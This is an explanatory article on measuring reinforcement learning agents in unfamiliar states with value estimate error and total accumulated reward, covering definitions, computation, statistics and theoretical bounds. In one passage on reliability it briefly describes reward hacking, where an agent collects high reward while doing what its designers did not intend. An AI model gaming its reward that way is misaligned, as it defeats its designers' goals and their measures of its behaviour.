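# Value prediction error and expected return in unfamiliar states as measures of a reinforcement learning agent's reliability

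## Agents, returns, value estimates and unfamiliar states

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings, and receives a numerical reward that indicates how well it is doing. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers picks the actions, predicts how much reward they will bring, or does both. Researchers usually score such an agent by starting it in the usual place and adding up the reward it collects, so the score covers only the situations that the agent's own behaviour leads it into.

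*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed two other measures. Total accumulated reward (TAR) is the reward the agent collects when an experimenter starts it in a state it would not normally be in. Value estimate error (VEE) is the gap between the reward the agent's network predicts from that state and the reward the agent gets. The two measures are meant to show whether an agent that does well in training would also behave acceptably in unfamiliar states.

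### Returns and three kinds of value

A state describes the environment at one moment. In a maze, it gives the positions of the walls, the exit and the agent. At every step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

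The return is the sum of the rewards from some state onward. Most training methods discount it, multiplying each later reward by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

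The value of a state is the expected discounted return from it, which depends on the policy followed. The true value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent follows its own policy π from state s. The optimal value $v^*(s)$ is the expected return under the best possible policy. The value estimate $\hat v(s)$ is the agent's network's prediction of the true value. Each has a version for a state and a first action, written with a q. For example, $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π after that.

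A toy world from Murphy's overview shows how the optimal value of a state can differ from its value under an agent's own policy. Five cells stand one above the other, and the agent can move up or down. Entering either end cell finishes the episode, and only the bottom one gives a reward, which is 1. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values of the three cells in between are 1 for the lowest, 0.9 for the middle one and 0.81 for the highest. Suppose an agent has learned to go down from the lower two of these cells but up from the highest, and its network predicts a value of 0.8 for the highest. The agent's true value there is 0, because going up ends the episode without a reward. The prediction is therefore only 0.01 below the optimal value but 0.8 above what this agent will get.

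If every episode starts in the middle cell, nobody will notice the flaw. The agent goes down twice and collects its reward every time, so it never enters the flawed cell, which is one step away from the start.

One way to train a network's value estimates is with rollouts, which means running the policy from a state to the end of the episode, adding up the discounted rewards, and averaging over many runs. This is slow and noisy, so many algorithms learn from single steps instead. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, they adjust $\hat v(s)$ towards $r + \gamma \hat v(s')$. The difference between these two quantities is the temporal-difference error. Its average over all the moves and next states that could follow from s under the policy is the Bellman error. Rollouts use rewards that the agent received, whereas a one-step update relies partly on the estimate $\hat v(s')$, so any error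 in that estimate spreads to $\hat v(s)$.

### Agents that act on their estimates and agents that don't

Whether a wrong estimate does any harm depends on what the agent uses it for.

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in a state and outputs a predicted value $\hat q(s,a)$ for every available action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the state came from images of the game screen. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, apart from occasional random moves to explore. Errors in the estimates can therefore change what the agent does, but only if they change which action ranks highest. The ranking stays the same if every estimate is 10 points too high, but when only one action is overestimated by that much, the agent may well take it.

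Picking the action with the highest estimated value is easy when there are only a few joystick moves to compare. It is much harder for a robot that can apply any force within a continuous range at each joint, because it can't compare every possible action. One alternative is to train a policy network that outputs the action directly. This training is noisy, so many algorithms reduce the noise by adding a second network, the critic, which predicts value.

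*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, the policy plays for a fixed number of steps. For each step, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards that followed, adds the critic's discounted value estimate for the last state of the stretch, and subtracts the critic's estimate for the state in which the policy acted. The result estimates the action's advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The critic is used only to calculate these advantages, so deleting it after training would not change the agent's actions.

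Soft actor-critic (SAC) links the two networks more closely. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) train the policy to favour actions to which the critic gives high values, but after training the policy again chooses actions without the critic. SAC's critic predicts reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, so comparing its predictions with the plain reward would count the bonus as prediction error.

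A DQN, then, uses its value estimates to choose actions, while PPO and SAC agents choose actions with a separate policy, and the value estimate is a forecast made alongside that choice. The forecast may still reveal something about what the agent learned in training, but a PPO critic can be badly wrong in an unfamiliar state where the policy does fine, and the policy can do badly in a state where the critic is accurate.

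### Why a held-out test set doesn't carry over

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the standard check for generalisation is to test the model on examples kept out of training. Reinforcement learning long lacked such a check. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that work on popular benchmarks such as the Atari games tests a policy in exactly the environment it was trained in, so the gap between training and test performance is zero by construction. They also report that these policies do badly in even slightly altered versions of the environment, and often fail when only the random seed that sets up the episode is new.

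Witty and colleagues give two reasons why testing an agent on a held-back part of its recorded experience is misleading. First, the agent's policy determines which data exist. If an agent always turns left at the first junction of a maze, its records come largely from the left-hand corridor, and so will a test set made from a tenth of them. Such a test checks how well the learner uses the data it has collected, but not how well it explored, so an agent could pass while coping with only a very small part of the maze. Second, any realistic application has so many states that a deployed agent will probably meet new ones.

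Holding back whole environments works better. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol trains an agent on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and then tests it on the full range of levels, most of which are new to it. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at the test score first and using the gap between training and test scores only as a supplement, since an agent that acts at random will probably also have a gap of zero. They object that relying wholly on generated levels limits how precise the research can be. A new level differs from the old ones in many ways at once, so researchers can't tell from a low score which difference caused it.

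### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues sort the environment's states into three groups by how the trained agent could come to be in them, without using its training records.

- An *on-policy* state is one that the agent meets, with more than some negligible probability, when it follows its own policy from the usual start.
- An *off-policy* state is one that some other policy could reach from the usual start but the agent's own does not.
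- An *unreachable* state is a valid state that no policy can reach from the usual start.

Their illustration is a gridworld, a small board of square cells. The agent always starts in the same cell, earns a reward of 1 at a goal cell, and has three actions: right, right and up, and right and down. Every move takes it one column to the right. The cells on its usual route are on-policy, and the others it could reach with a different sequence of moves are off-policy. The upper left corner, the lower left corner, and another low corner just behind a wall are unreachable because entering them would take a steeper climb or descent than the moves allow. If an experimenter placed the agent in the upper left corner, however, it could still get to the goal.

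"Unfamiliar" covers both off-policy and unreachable states, but unreachable states make the stronger test. An agent with no neural network, only a lookup table with a separate entry for each cell, can learn the right value for every reachable cell if it explores for long enough. It would then pass any test in on-policy or off-policy states without having generalised at all. Its entry for the upper left corner, which it can't reach, would still hold its initial value. An agent may also have passed through an off-policy state early in training, when its policy was different, and outside evaluators often have no training records to check. Success in an off-policy state could therefore be due to memory, although failure there is still informative.

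The word "off-policy" also describes algorithms. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, an on-policy algorithm such as PPO trains only on the agent's recent experience, while off-policy algorithms such as DQN and SAC can also use older experience or experience from another source. A PPO agent still has off-policy states, like any other agent.

### What doesn't count as a state

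Witty and colleagues count a situation as a state only if the environment's rules define what happens next. A game screen filled with random pixels is not a state, because it shows no player or enemies to which the rules could apply. The game has far fewer states than there are possible pixel images. Feeding a network random pixels may be interesting for other reasons, but there is no true return to compare with its prediction.

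Changing the rules is a different kind of test because the best action in a given state may change too. If enemies in a game start to move by a new rule, an agent that keeps taking the old best action has not necessarily misread the state. Witty and colleagues class this as transfer learning, the study of how well old knowledge serves a new task. When they change only the starting state, the agent can return to states it knows and use its policy there as before.

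Whether a change counts as new rules or a new state depends partly on what the agent can see. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) use a gridworld called Four Rooms in which the doorways move between episodes. A step that used to pass through a doorway now hits a wall, which could be called a change of rules, but the layout can equally be treated as part of the state because the agent sees the whole board. They prove more generally that if the agent's observation contains everything that affects rewards and movement, a family of environments with different rules is equivalent to one environment with different starting states. On this view, a change is truly a change of rules only if the agent cannot see it.

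### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Much of the literature calls unfamiliar situations "out-of-distribution", but authors disagree about which situations the term covers. In *Explore-Go* (2024), by Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, an agent has to walk to a green square. A test that moves the agent's starting cell begins in a reachable state, because the agent could have walked there during training, but every state in a test with a new background colour is unreachable, because no action changes the background. *Explore-Go* calls both tests "in-distribution" because the same random generator supplies the starts for training and testing. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* uses the term in the same way, and its example of out-of-distribution generalisation is a robot that trains in simulation and then works in the real world.

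Other papers use terms more loosely. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses "out-of-distribution generalization" when an agent faces unseen variants of its environment, including ones near the variant it trained on. The meaning of "extrapolation" also varies. Witty and colleagues use it for performance in unreachable states of any kind, while *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for performance when the environment's settings lie outside the limits used in training.

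Whether a test situation came from the same generator as the training situations and whether the agent could have reached it from a training start are separate questions. A new Procgen level whose layout matches no training level comes from the same generator, but the agent could not have reached it. If a tester always places the agent in one remote but accessible corner of a maze, the generator has changed, but the agent could still have reached that state. So an "in-distribution" test is not necessarily easy, and an agent that fails in an unreachable state may have failed on something quite ordinary.

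### What "reliable" means

For these measures, an agent is reliable if it behaves acceptably in the states it should be able to handle. Witty and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose agent was trained on typical road surfaces and drives erratically on a newly paved road. This failure counts against the agent because new paving is a small change that a driving policy should handle. A low return does not count against the agent if even the best possible policy would earn nothing from that state.

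Someone has to decide what an agent should be able to handle. Witty and colleagues advise choosing test changes to match the variation expected where the agent will work, so a verdict of "reliable" depends on how accurate that expectation is.

Both measures are based on reward, so using them to judge whether an agent behaves acceptably also assumes that the reward reflects what its designers wanted. Murphy's overview describes reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted because they specified the reward badly. Such an agent could collect a full return from an unreachable state, and predict that return exactly, while behaving unacceptably.

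## The two measures and how they are computed

Witty and colleagues define an agent as generalising well when its value estimate is within δ of the return it collects and that return is within β of the best possible return. Both δ and β are small positive thresholds.

### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

An agent has high *repetition* performance if, in every on-policy state s,

$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

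It has high *interpolation* performance if, in every off-policy state s and for every action a,

$$|\hat q(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$$

High *extrapolation* performance means the same two inequalities hold for every action in every unreachable state. A policy counts as reaching a state when its probability of doing so exceeds α, another small number.

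Most published scores test repetition, which Witty and colleagues call the weakest of the three definitions, and they test only its β condition, because they record return but not the value estimate. *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the workshop version of the paper, by Witty, Lee and colleagues, states that all three definitions assume the agent explicitly outputs a value estimate. An agent with only a policy network has no $\hat v$, so only the β condition applies to it.

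Because $q_\pi(s,a)$ fixes the first action, switching from v to q means that the interpolation and extrapolation conditions don't directly test the action the agent would pick in s. This isn't a problem for a DQN, because if all its estimates are within δ of the true values, the action it ranks highest is less than 2δ worse than the best one, so its return from s is within β + 2δ of the optimum.

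An agent with a separate policy network has no such guarantee. In the column of five cells from the previous section, the agent wrongly goes up from the highest of the three middle cells. Going up from there is worth 0 under any policy. Going down is worth 0.81 under both the agent's policy and the best policy, because the agent behaves well from the next cell onward. The β condition therefore holds for both actions. If a critic also predicted both values correctly, the agent would meet the definition of interpolation and still leave by the wrong end. For such agents it is safer to use the state-value inequalities everywhere, as the two practical measures do.

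All three definitions also require their conditions to hold in every state, so an agent fails if it violates them in even one. Researchers cannot check every state in a large environment, so they sample states and measure how far the agent is from meeting the conditions.

### VEE and TAR

Value estimate error stands in for the δ condition:

$$\mathrm{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

It is positive when the agent expects too much. Total accumulated reward stands in for the β condition:

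$$\mathrm{TAR}_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

This is the expected return from s without a discount. (In their paragraph on the measures, Witty and colleagues write the second threshold as γ, but they mean β.)

TAR corresponds less closely to β than VEE does to δ. The β condition concerns the shortfall from the optimal value, while TAR is only a total. A high TAR suggests a small shortfall, but it is hard to interpret without the optimal value, which is rarely known outside small environments, or a substitute for it.

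Leaving out the discount can also change how TAR ranks agents. Suppose one agent collects a reward of 10 after 100 steps and another collects 9 after a single step. The first has the higher TAR, but at γ = 0.99 its reward is worth only about 3.7 at the start, so its discounted value is far lower than the second agent's. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, defend undiscounted scoring for tasks that have no discount of their own. In such tasks the discount is a setting inside the learning algorithm, and performance should be the plain sum of rewards. On that view TAR is the right score for behaviour, while VEE has to use the discount because the network predicts discounted return.

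### The procedure

Measuring both quantities in one state takes six steps.

1. **Choose the state.** It must be valid under the environment's rules. The experimenter should settle how to pick states before seeing any results, since a few hand-picked failures don't give a failure rate.
2. **Set the simulator to it.** This includes everything that affects what happens next and everything the agent sees. The game-playing agents that Witty and colleagues tested receive the current screen and the three before it, so an experimenter who moves the player also has to decide what the three earlier screens show.
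3. **Read the value estimate before the agent moves.** For a DQN this is the highest $\hat q(s,a)$. For PPO it is the critic's output. SAC's critic scores a state together with an action, so the experimenter averages its output over actions drawn from the policy.
4. **Run the policy from that state, many times.** The agent must not learn during these rollouts, and every reward goes into the record.
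5. **Average and subtract.** The mean discounted return estimates $v_\pi(s)$, and subtracting it from the value estimate gives VEE. The mean undiscounted return gives TAR.
6. **Repeat from the usual start.** This is the control condition. If the agent's estimates are 7 too high there as well, it has a poor value network generally, and the same error in an unfamiliar state is no evidence of a failure to generalise.

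The number of rollouts a state needs depends on how random the environment and the policy are. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Neither the simulator nor the policy had any randomness, so one rollout gave almost the exact true value. They reset the simulator to a given state and action and ran the policy for 1,000 steps, and did this for 1,000 recorded moves in each test set.

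When returns are random, the experimenter has to trade off the number of states against the number of rollouts from each. *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021) used 20 state-action pairs with 20 rollouts from each, and *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) used 1,000 pairs with 3 rollouts from each. Many states with few rollouts each are enough to estimate the average error well, but measuring the error in one particular state, such as a car's position just before a crash, takes many rollouts from that state.

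Another method takes less computation because it needs no resets. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, ran whole episodes and compared the critic's estimate at every step with the discounted rewards that followed. Each episode yields hundreds of comparisons, but only for states that the agent's own policy visits, which matter least here. Successive comparisons are also far from independent because they share most of their rewards. Resets are therefore worth the extra computation for unfamiliar states.

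The rollouts have to follow the policy being evaluated. Deep Q-learning complicates this because it estimates the optimal values and has no separate policy. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) explains that researchers handle this by running the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the agent also takes random exploratory actions during the rollouts, they lower the return and make the estimates look more optimistic than they are.

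Some researchers avoid rollouts by using the Bellman error, which can be computed from single steps, but Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues found it a poor substitute for value prediction error.

### A worked example

An experimenter places a DQN in an unfamiliar state, where its highest value estimate is 8.0. Four rollouts from that state give returns of 1, 0, 2 and 1. The rewards come within the first few steps, so discounting barely changes the returns.

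The mean return, 1.0, is the estimate of both the true value and TAR. The four returns have a standard deviation of 0.82, which divided by the square root of 4 gives a standard error of 0.41. VEE is 8.0 − 1.0 = +7.0. The 95 percent confidence interval, based on Student's t-distribution to allow for the small sample, is 1.0 ± 1.3 for the true value and 5.7 to 8.3 for VEE. Four returns are too few to check the distribution's assumptions, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

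A second agent collects the same four returns from the same state but predicts 1.1. Its VEE is +0.1, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.4, so its true error may well be zero. The experimenter would need about 67 rollouts to reduce the standard error to 0.1. Four rollouts are enough to distinguish the two agents by VEE, though their returns are identical.

That doesn't make the second agent's behaviour any better. If the best possible policy would collect 8 from this state, both agents fall 7 short, and the first agent's prediction matches the best possible return but overestimates the return it will actually get. If the best possible return is 1, both agents behave optimally and the first only makes an inaccurate prediction.

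An agent can also easily have a low VEE without earning a high return. One that always stands still, collects nothing and predicts 0 has a VEE of zero in every state. An agent that predicts 1 and collects 8 has a VEE of −7, even though its behaviour is unobjectionable.

### Making the return match the prediction

The subtraction is meaningful only if the network's prediction and the measured return are the same kind of quantity. Several common mismatches produce far larger errors than a failure to generalise would.

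The most basic one is to compare a discounted prediction with an undiscounted total. Take an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step for 500 steps. Its undiscounted return is 500. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is

$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{500}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 99.3$$

A network that outputs 99.3 is exactly right, but an experimenter who subtracts TAR from that output will report an underestimate of about 401. The same mistake can also hide an overestimate. If the network output 300, its prediction would be about three times the correct value, but the experimenter would still report an underestimate.

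Clipped rewards cause a similar problem. Many Atari agents train on simplified rewards because scores differ so much between games. In the set-up that Witty and colleagues used, any increase in the score counts as a reward of 1, and everything else counts as 0. If an agent scores 10, 50 and then 100 points, the game score is 160 but the agent's total reward is 3. The agent's value estimate predicts clipped rewards, so the rollouts used to compute VEE must use them too. TAR can use either clipped rewards or game points, provided that the experimenter says which. Game points may be the better choice if they are what people care about, although the agent's training rewarded the 100-point move no more than the 10-point one.

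Then there is the question of when to stop. A rollout in a task without an end has to stop somewhere, and the rewards after that point are missing from the return. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, stopping after H steps leaves out at most

$$\frac{\gamma^H r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, stopping a rollout after 1,000 steps leaves out up to 0.004 of discounted reward, but stopping after 100 steps can leave out almost 37. With γ = 0.999, even 1,000 steps can leave out 368 of a possible 1,000. *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) ran its reference rollouts for 10,000 steps to make the omitted reward negligible. Longer rollouts don't solve the problem for TAR, because without a discount the total may grow for as long as the agent runs. A TAR figure for such a task should therefore be reported with its horizon.

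Time limits are a subtler case of this. The MuJoCo tasks stop after 1,000 steps, but the robot's inputs don't include the time. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues follow the standard practice of treating an episode as over only if it ends before the limit, for instance because the robot has fallen. The network therefore learns to predict rewards as if the episode would continue past the limit. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and an experimenter starts it in a state taken from step 900, with the old clock still running. The network predicts about 100, but the rollout stops after 100 steps with a discounted return of about 63, so VEE is +37 even though the prediction was correct. The experimenter can avoid this error by restarting the clock when the rollout begins.

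Short episode limits also distort TAR, especially for agents that get stuck. Patterson and colleagues trained agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock itself out of a valley and loses a point at every step. They cut off episodes after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. Shorter limits made average performance look better and the differences between runs look smaller, because a car that never gets out loses 200 points under the shortest limit and 10,000 under the longest. Getting stuck is a likely failure in an unfamiliar state, so a short limit can hide the failures the test is meant to detect.

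SAC needs a correction of its own, since its critic's prediction includes a bonus for unpredictable actions. In the training target that Chen and colleagues use, the bonus for an action a in state s is $-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where α is now the weight of the bonus. It starts with the second action, because the critic takes the first as given. The return that matches the prediction is therefore

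$$r_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left( r_{t+k} - \alpha \log \pi(a_{t+k} \mid s_{t+k}) \right)$$

If the weighted bonus averages 0.2 per step and γ = 0.99, it adds almost 20 to a correct estimate. TAR should leave the bonus out because acting unpredictably is not part of the task.

### Signs, averages and scales

VEE can be positive or negative, and the δ condition limits its absolute value. When VEE is averaged over states, positive and negative errors can cancel. An agent that overestimates value by 5 in half the states and underestimates it by 5 in the rest has an average VEE of zero but an average absolute error of 5.

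The signed average is a good measure of whether the network tends to overestimate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, compared the average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes, and found clear overestimation in a widely used actor-critic algorithm. Taking the highest of several imperfect estimates tends to produce this bias. Suppose three actions are all worth 1 but are estimated at 0, 1 and 2. The errors average zero, but an algorithm that takes the highest estimate will value the state at 2. According to *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020), one-step updates can then enlarge a small upward error, because each estimate builds on the next.

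Both the signed and the squared average are worth keeping, because the signed average alone can miss growth in the size of the errors. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* plots the signed errors of a value network that had guided the training of a policy, and then those of a fresh network trained on separately collected data. The fresh network did not have the same upward bias, but its squared error still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the behaviour in the data.

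Noise in the rollouts inflates absolute errors. In the worked example, the measured mean return has a standard error of 0.41, so even a network with perfect predictions would show an average absolute error of about 0.33 over many such states. Averaging signed errors over many states cancels this noise. For absolute errors, the control condition helps only if its returns are about equally noisy. Otherwise the experimenter needs more rollouts per state.

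Chen and colleagues report both the mean and the standard deviation of the signed error. They argue that the standard deviation matters just as much as the mean, since a uniform error leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Their figures cover only actions that the policy took, so they don't directly show whether the ranking is right. To check that, an experimenter has to force each available action in turn, let the policy take over, and compare the returns with the corresponding $\hat q(s,a)$. With five possible moves, this takes five times as many rollouts. The definitions of interpolation and extrapolation also require this procedure.

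An error of 7 may be large in one task and trivial in another, so most papers normalize VEE. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues divide it by the agent's average true value in on-policy states, which ranged from about 389 to 1,382 across five simulated robots. Chen and colleagues use a similar method but divide by the absolute value of the average, so that a negative average doesn't flip the error's sign. Both methods give inflated results when the average is near zero.

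Witty and colleagues instead divide the average VEE in each test condition by the TAR in that same condition, which makes the result harder to interpret. If VEE is 5 in two conditions but TAR is 50 in the first and 5 in the second, the normalised errors are 0.1 and 1, even though the network's predictions were equally far off. The ratio also divides a discounted quantity by an undiscounted one. Dividing by a fixed number from the control condition avoids both problems.

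Even without any division, VEE and return are linked by arithmetic. If a network outputs 50 in every state, each point of discounted return that the agent loses adds a point to VEE. The two then have a correlation of −1, even though the network's output is the same in every state. A strong negative correlation between them is therefore weak evidence that choosing good actions and judging states are related abilities. Plotting $\hat v$ against the return is more informative, because it shows whether the prediction falls when the agent is about to do badly.

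### Why TAR needs a yardstick

A TAR of 0 may mean that the agent failed or that no reward was available from that state. Witty and colleagues point out that when the optimal value is zero, TAR cannot be used to assess generalisation, but VEE may be, because an agent that has generalised to the state should predict a value of about 0. Even when the optimal value is not zero, a drop in TAR from the control condition to an altered one can reflect the agent's failure, the greater difficulty of the altered condition, or both.

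One remedy is to start two agents in the same state. The optimal value is then the same for both, so the agent that collects more reward is closer to it (leaving aside the effect of the discount). The comparison is only relative, so both agents may still be bad. It can also be unfair without anyone noticing, because a state that is off-policy for one agent may be on-policy for the other. Testing in unreachable states avoids this problem if both agents trained from the same starting states.

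Witty and colleagues also use benchmark agents, each trained from scratch in one altered condition. Suppose the tested agent earns a return of 100 in the control condition and 30 in an altered one. If the benchmark agent for that altered condition earns 95, the tested agent missed a good return that was available. If the benchmark agent earns 35, the altered condition may be hard.

Comparison with a benchmark agent supports only a tentative conclusion, because the benchmark's return is a lower bound on what the best policy could collect. Training can also go badly for the benchmark; one of the five in the study reached only 14 percent of the baseline agent's normal score. The method also requires a full training run for every condition. Human scores are another possible basis for comparison, but they have their own difficulties.

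### Reporting the uncertainty

Chance affects an average VEE or TAR through the rollouts that happened, the states the experimenter drew, and the agent that training produced. Two training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, can produce quite different agents.

Suppose an experimenter trains n agents, draws m fresh states for each, and runs k rollouts from every state. The variance of the overall average is then roughly

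$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{state}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{nmk}$$

where each σ is the standard deviation due to one source. Let these be 2, 3 and 4, with 5 agents, 20 states and 10 rollouts. The standard error is 0.95. Doubling the rollouts leaves it at 0.95, while doubling the number of agents brings it down to 0.67. A thousand rollouts from one trained agent still amount to a single sample of the training method, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

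The seed term belongs in the sum only if the claim is about a training method. Showing that a method produces reliable agents requires training several with different seeds, whereas checking whether one particular agent is fit for use requires testing only that agent, on many states.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed that a handful of runs is weak evidence for claims about methods. The researchers trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of the runs, treating each subset as a separate study. Median scores varied so much between subsets that ranking the algorithms by them could give the wrong order. The uncertainty was still substantial with 50 runs, while papers in the field typically used 3 to 10.

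They recommend reporting a bootstrap interval. To compute it, the experimenter draws runs at random from the existing results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After many such draws, the interval is the range that contains 95 percent of the averages. In their tests this worked well with 10 runs per game, but intervals from 3 runs were too narrow. Their version resamples each game's runs separately, which is right when every game has its own trained agents. Tests of unfamiliar states usually put the same agents through several conditions, and an agent that does badly in one may do badly in all. The experimenter should then resample whole agents, keeping each agent's results together.

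Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean as a summary score, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This mean resists outliers better than the ordinary mean and needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a difference between algorithms.

For a question about reliability, however, the lowest quarter may be the part that matters. If eight agents collect 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0 from an unfamiliar state, the mean is 7.5 but the interquartile mean is 10. Patterson and colleagues raise this objection and report that, in almost every environment they tried, DQN training occasionally produced a disastrous agent. Some agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. In one environment about 5 percent of runs went badly wrong, so an experimenter who trains 10 agents there has a 60 percent chance of seeing no bad runs.

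Other summaries take failed runs into account. Agarwal and colleagues also propose performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each possible threshold, and the optimality gap, which measures how far scores fall short of a chosen target and ignores any amount above it. Patterson and colleagues suggest tolerance intervals, which give a range that contains, for example, the scores of 90 percent of the agents a method would produce, with 95 percent confidence. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, which shrinks towards zero width as runs accumulate, a tolerance interval continues to reflect how much the agents vary.

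The same approach suits VEE. The share of states in which its absolute value exceeds δ matches the definitions more closely than any average does. If an agent passes in all of 300 randomly drawn states, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent, and that figure applies only to states drawn in the same way.

Testing many conditions also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 comparisons at the 95 percent level, we should expect one false alarm even if the agent generalises perfectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends widening the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons, or controlling the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

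## What theory says about value error and good decisions

Accurate value estimates guarantee good decisions only if the agent chooses its actions by comparing those estimates, as a DQN does, and the estimates are accurate for the actions it rejects as well as the one it takes. VEE measures error only for the action taken, so an agent can have a VEE of zero in every state and still behave very badly.

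### A guarantee for agents that act on their estimates

Suppose that the policy π is greedy and that in every state and for every action, $\hat q(s,a)$ lies within δ of the true value $q_\pi(s,a)$. Then for any action a in any state s,

$$q_\pi(s,a) \le \hat q(s,a) + \delta \le \hat q(s,\pi(s)) + \delta \le q_\pi(s,\pi(s)) + 2\delta = v_\pi(s) + 2\delta$$

The outer two inequalities follow from the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle one holds because π(s) has the highest estimate. The agent could therefore gain at most 2δ by changing one action and then returning to its usual policy.

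A better policy might change the action at every step, and these gains add up. Let D be the largest shortfall, $v^*(s) - v_\pi(s)$, in any state. After the best first action a*, the best policy is ahead of the agent by at most D from the next state onward, which discounting reduces to γD. So

$$v^*(s) \le q_\pi(s,a^*) + \gamma D \le v_\pi(s) + 2\delta + \gamma D$$

In the state with the largest shortfall this gives D ≤ 2δ + γD, and therefore

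$$D \le \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

If every value estimate is accurate to within δ = 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent loses at most 20 in discounted return. If no reward exceeds 1, the highest possible discounted return is 100, so the agent could lose a fifth of that maximum.

It could also lose everything the task offers. For example, a task might have one state and two buttons, one that pays 0.2 and one that pays nothing, which the agent can keep pressing forever. The agent always presses the button that pays nothing, and it estimates the value of both at 0.1. Under its policy, pressing the paying button once is worth 0.2 and pressing the other is worth 0, so each estimate is off by exactly 0.1. The estimates are tied, so the greedy rule permits either button. The best policy earns 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20, while this agent earns 0 with a VEE of only +0.1. The course notes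 *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe a similar bound for state values as probably loose. This one is probably loose for most tasks too, but this example shows that no smaller bound would hold for all of them.

Whether value errors can change the agent's choice depends on how large they are compared with the gaps between action values. If the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than 2δ, errors of up to δ can't change the choice. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) notes that these gaps are often quite small in deep reinforcement learning, and mentions an agent for the Atari game Seaquest whose action values averaged 15. Errors of 0.1 are less than 1 percent of that average, but they could change the agent's choice wherever the values of the best two actions differ by less than 0.2.

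Bounds of this type go back to a result Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened it slightly and extended it to Q-learning. Their bound has the same form, 2ε/(1 − γ), but their ε is the distance between the estimates and the optimal values, $q^*$. They acknowledge that nobody can compute this distance in practice without knowing $q^*$. An experimenter can use rollouts to measure the distance to $q_\pi$, so the version above is closer to something that can be tested.

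Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss of discounted return doesn't always mean the agent nearly succeeded. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at a goal 60 steps away is worth only about 0.002 at the start. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore loses almost no discounted return, although its TAR is 0 instead of 1.

The guarantee requires accurate value estimates in the states that the best policy would enter from a given starting state, and the agent's own policy may never reach many of these. Accurate estimates along the agent's own route therefore don't show whether another route would have been better.

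### Accurate predictions of bad choices

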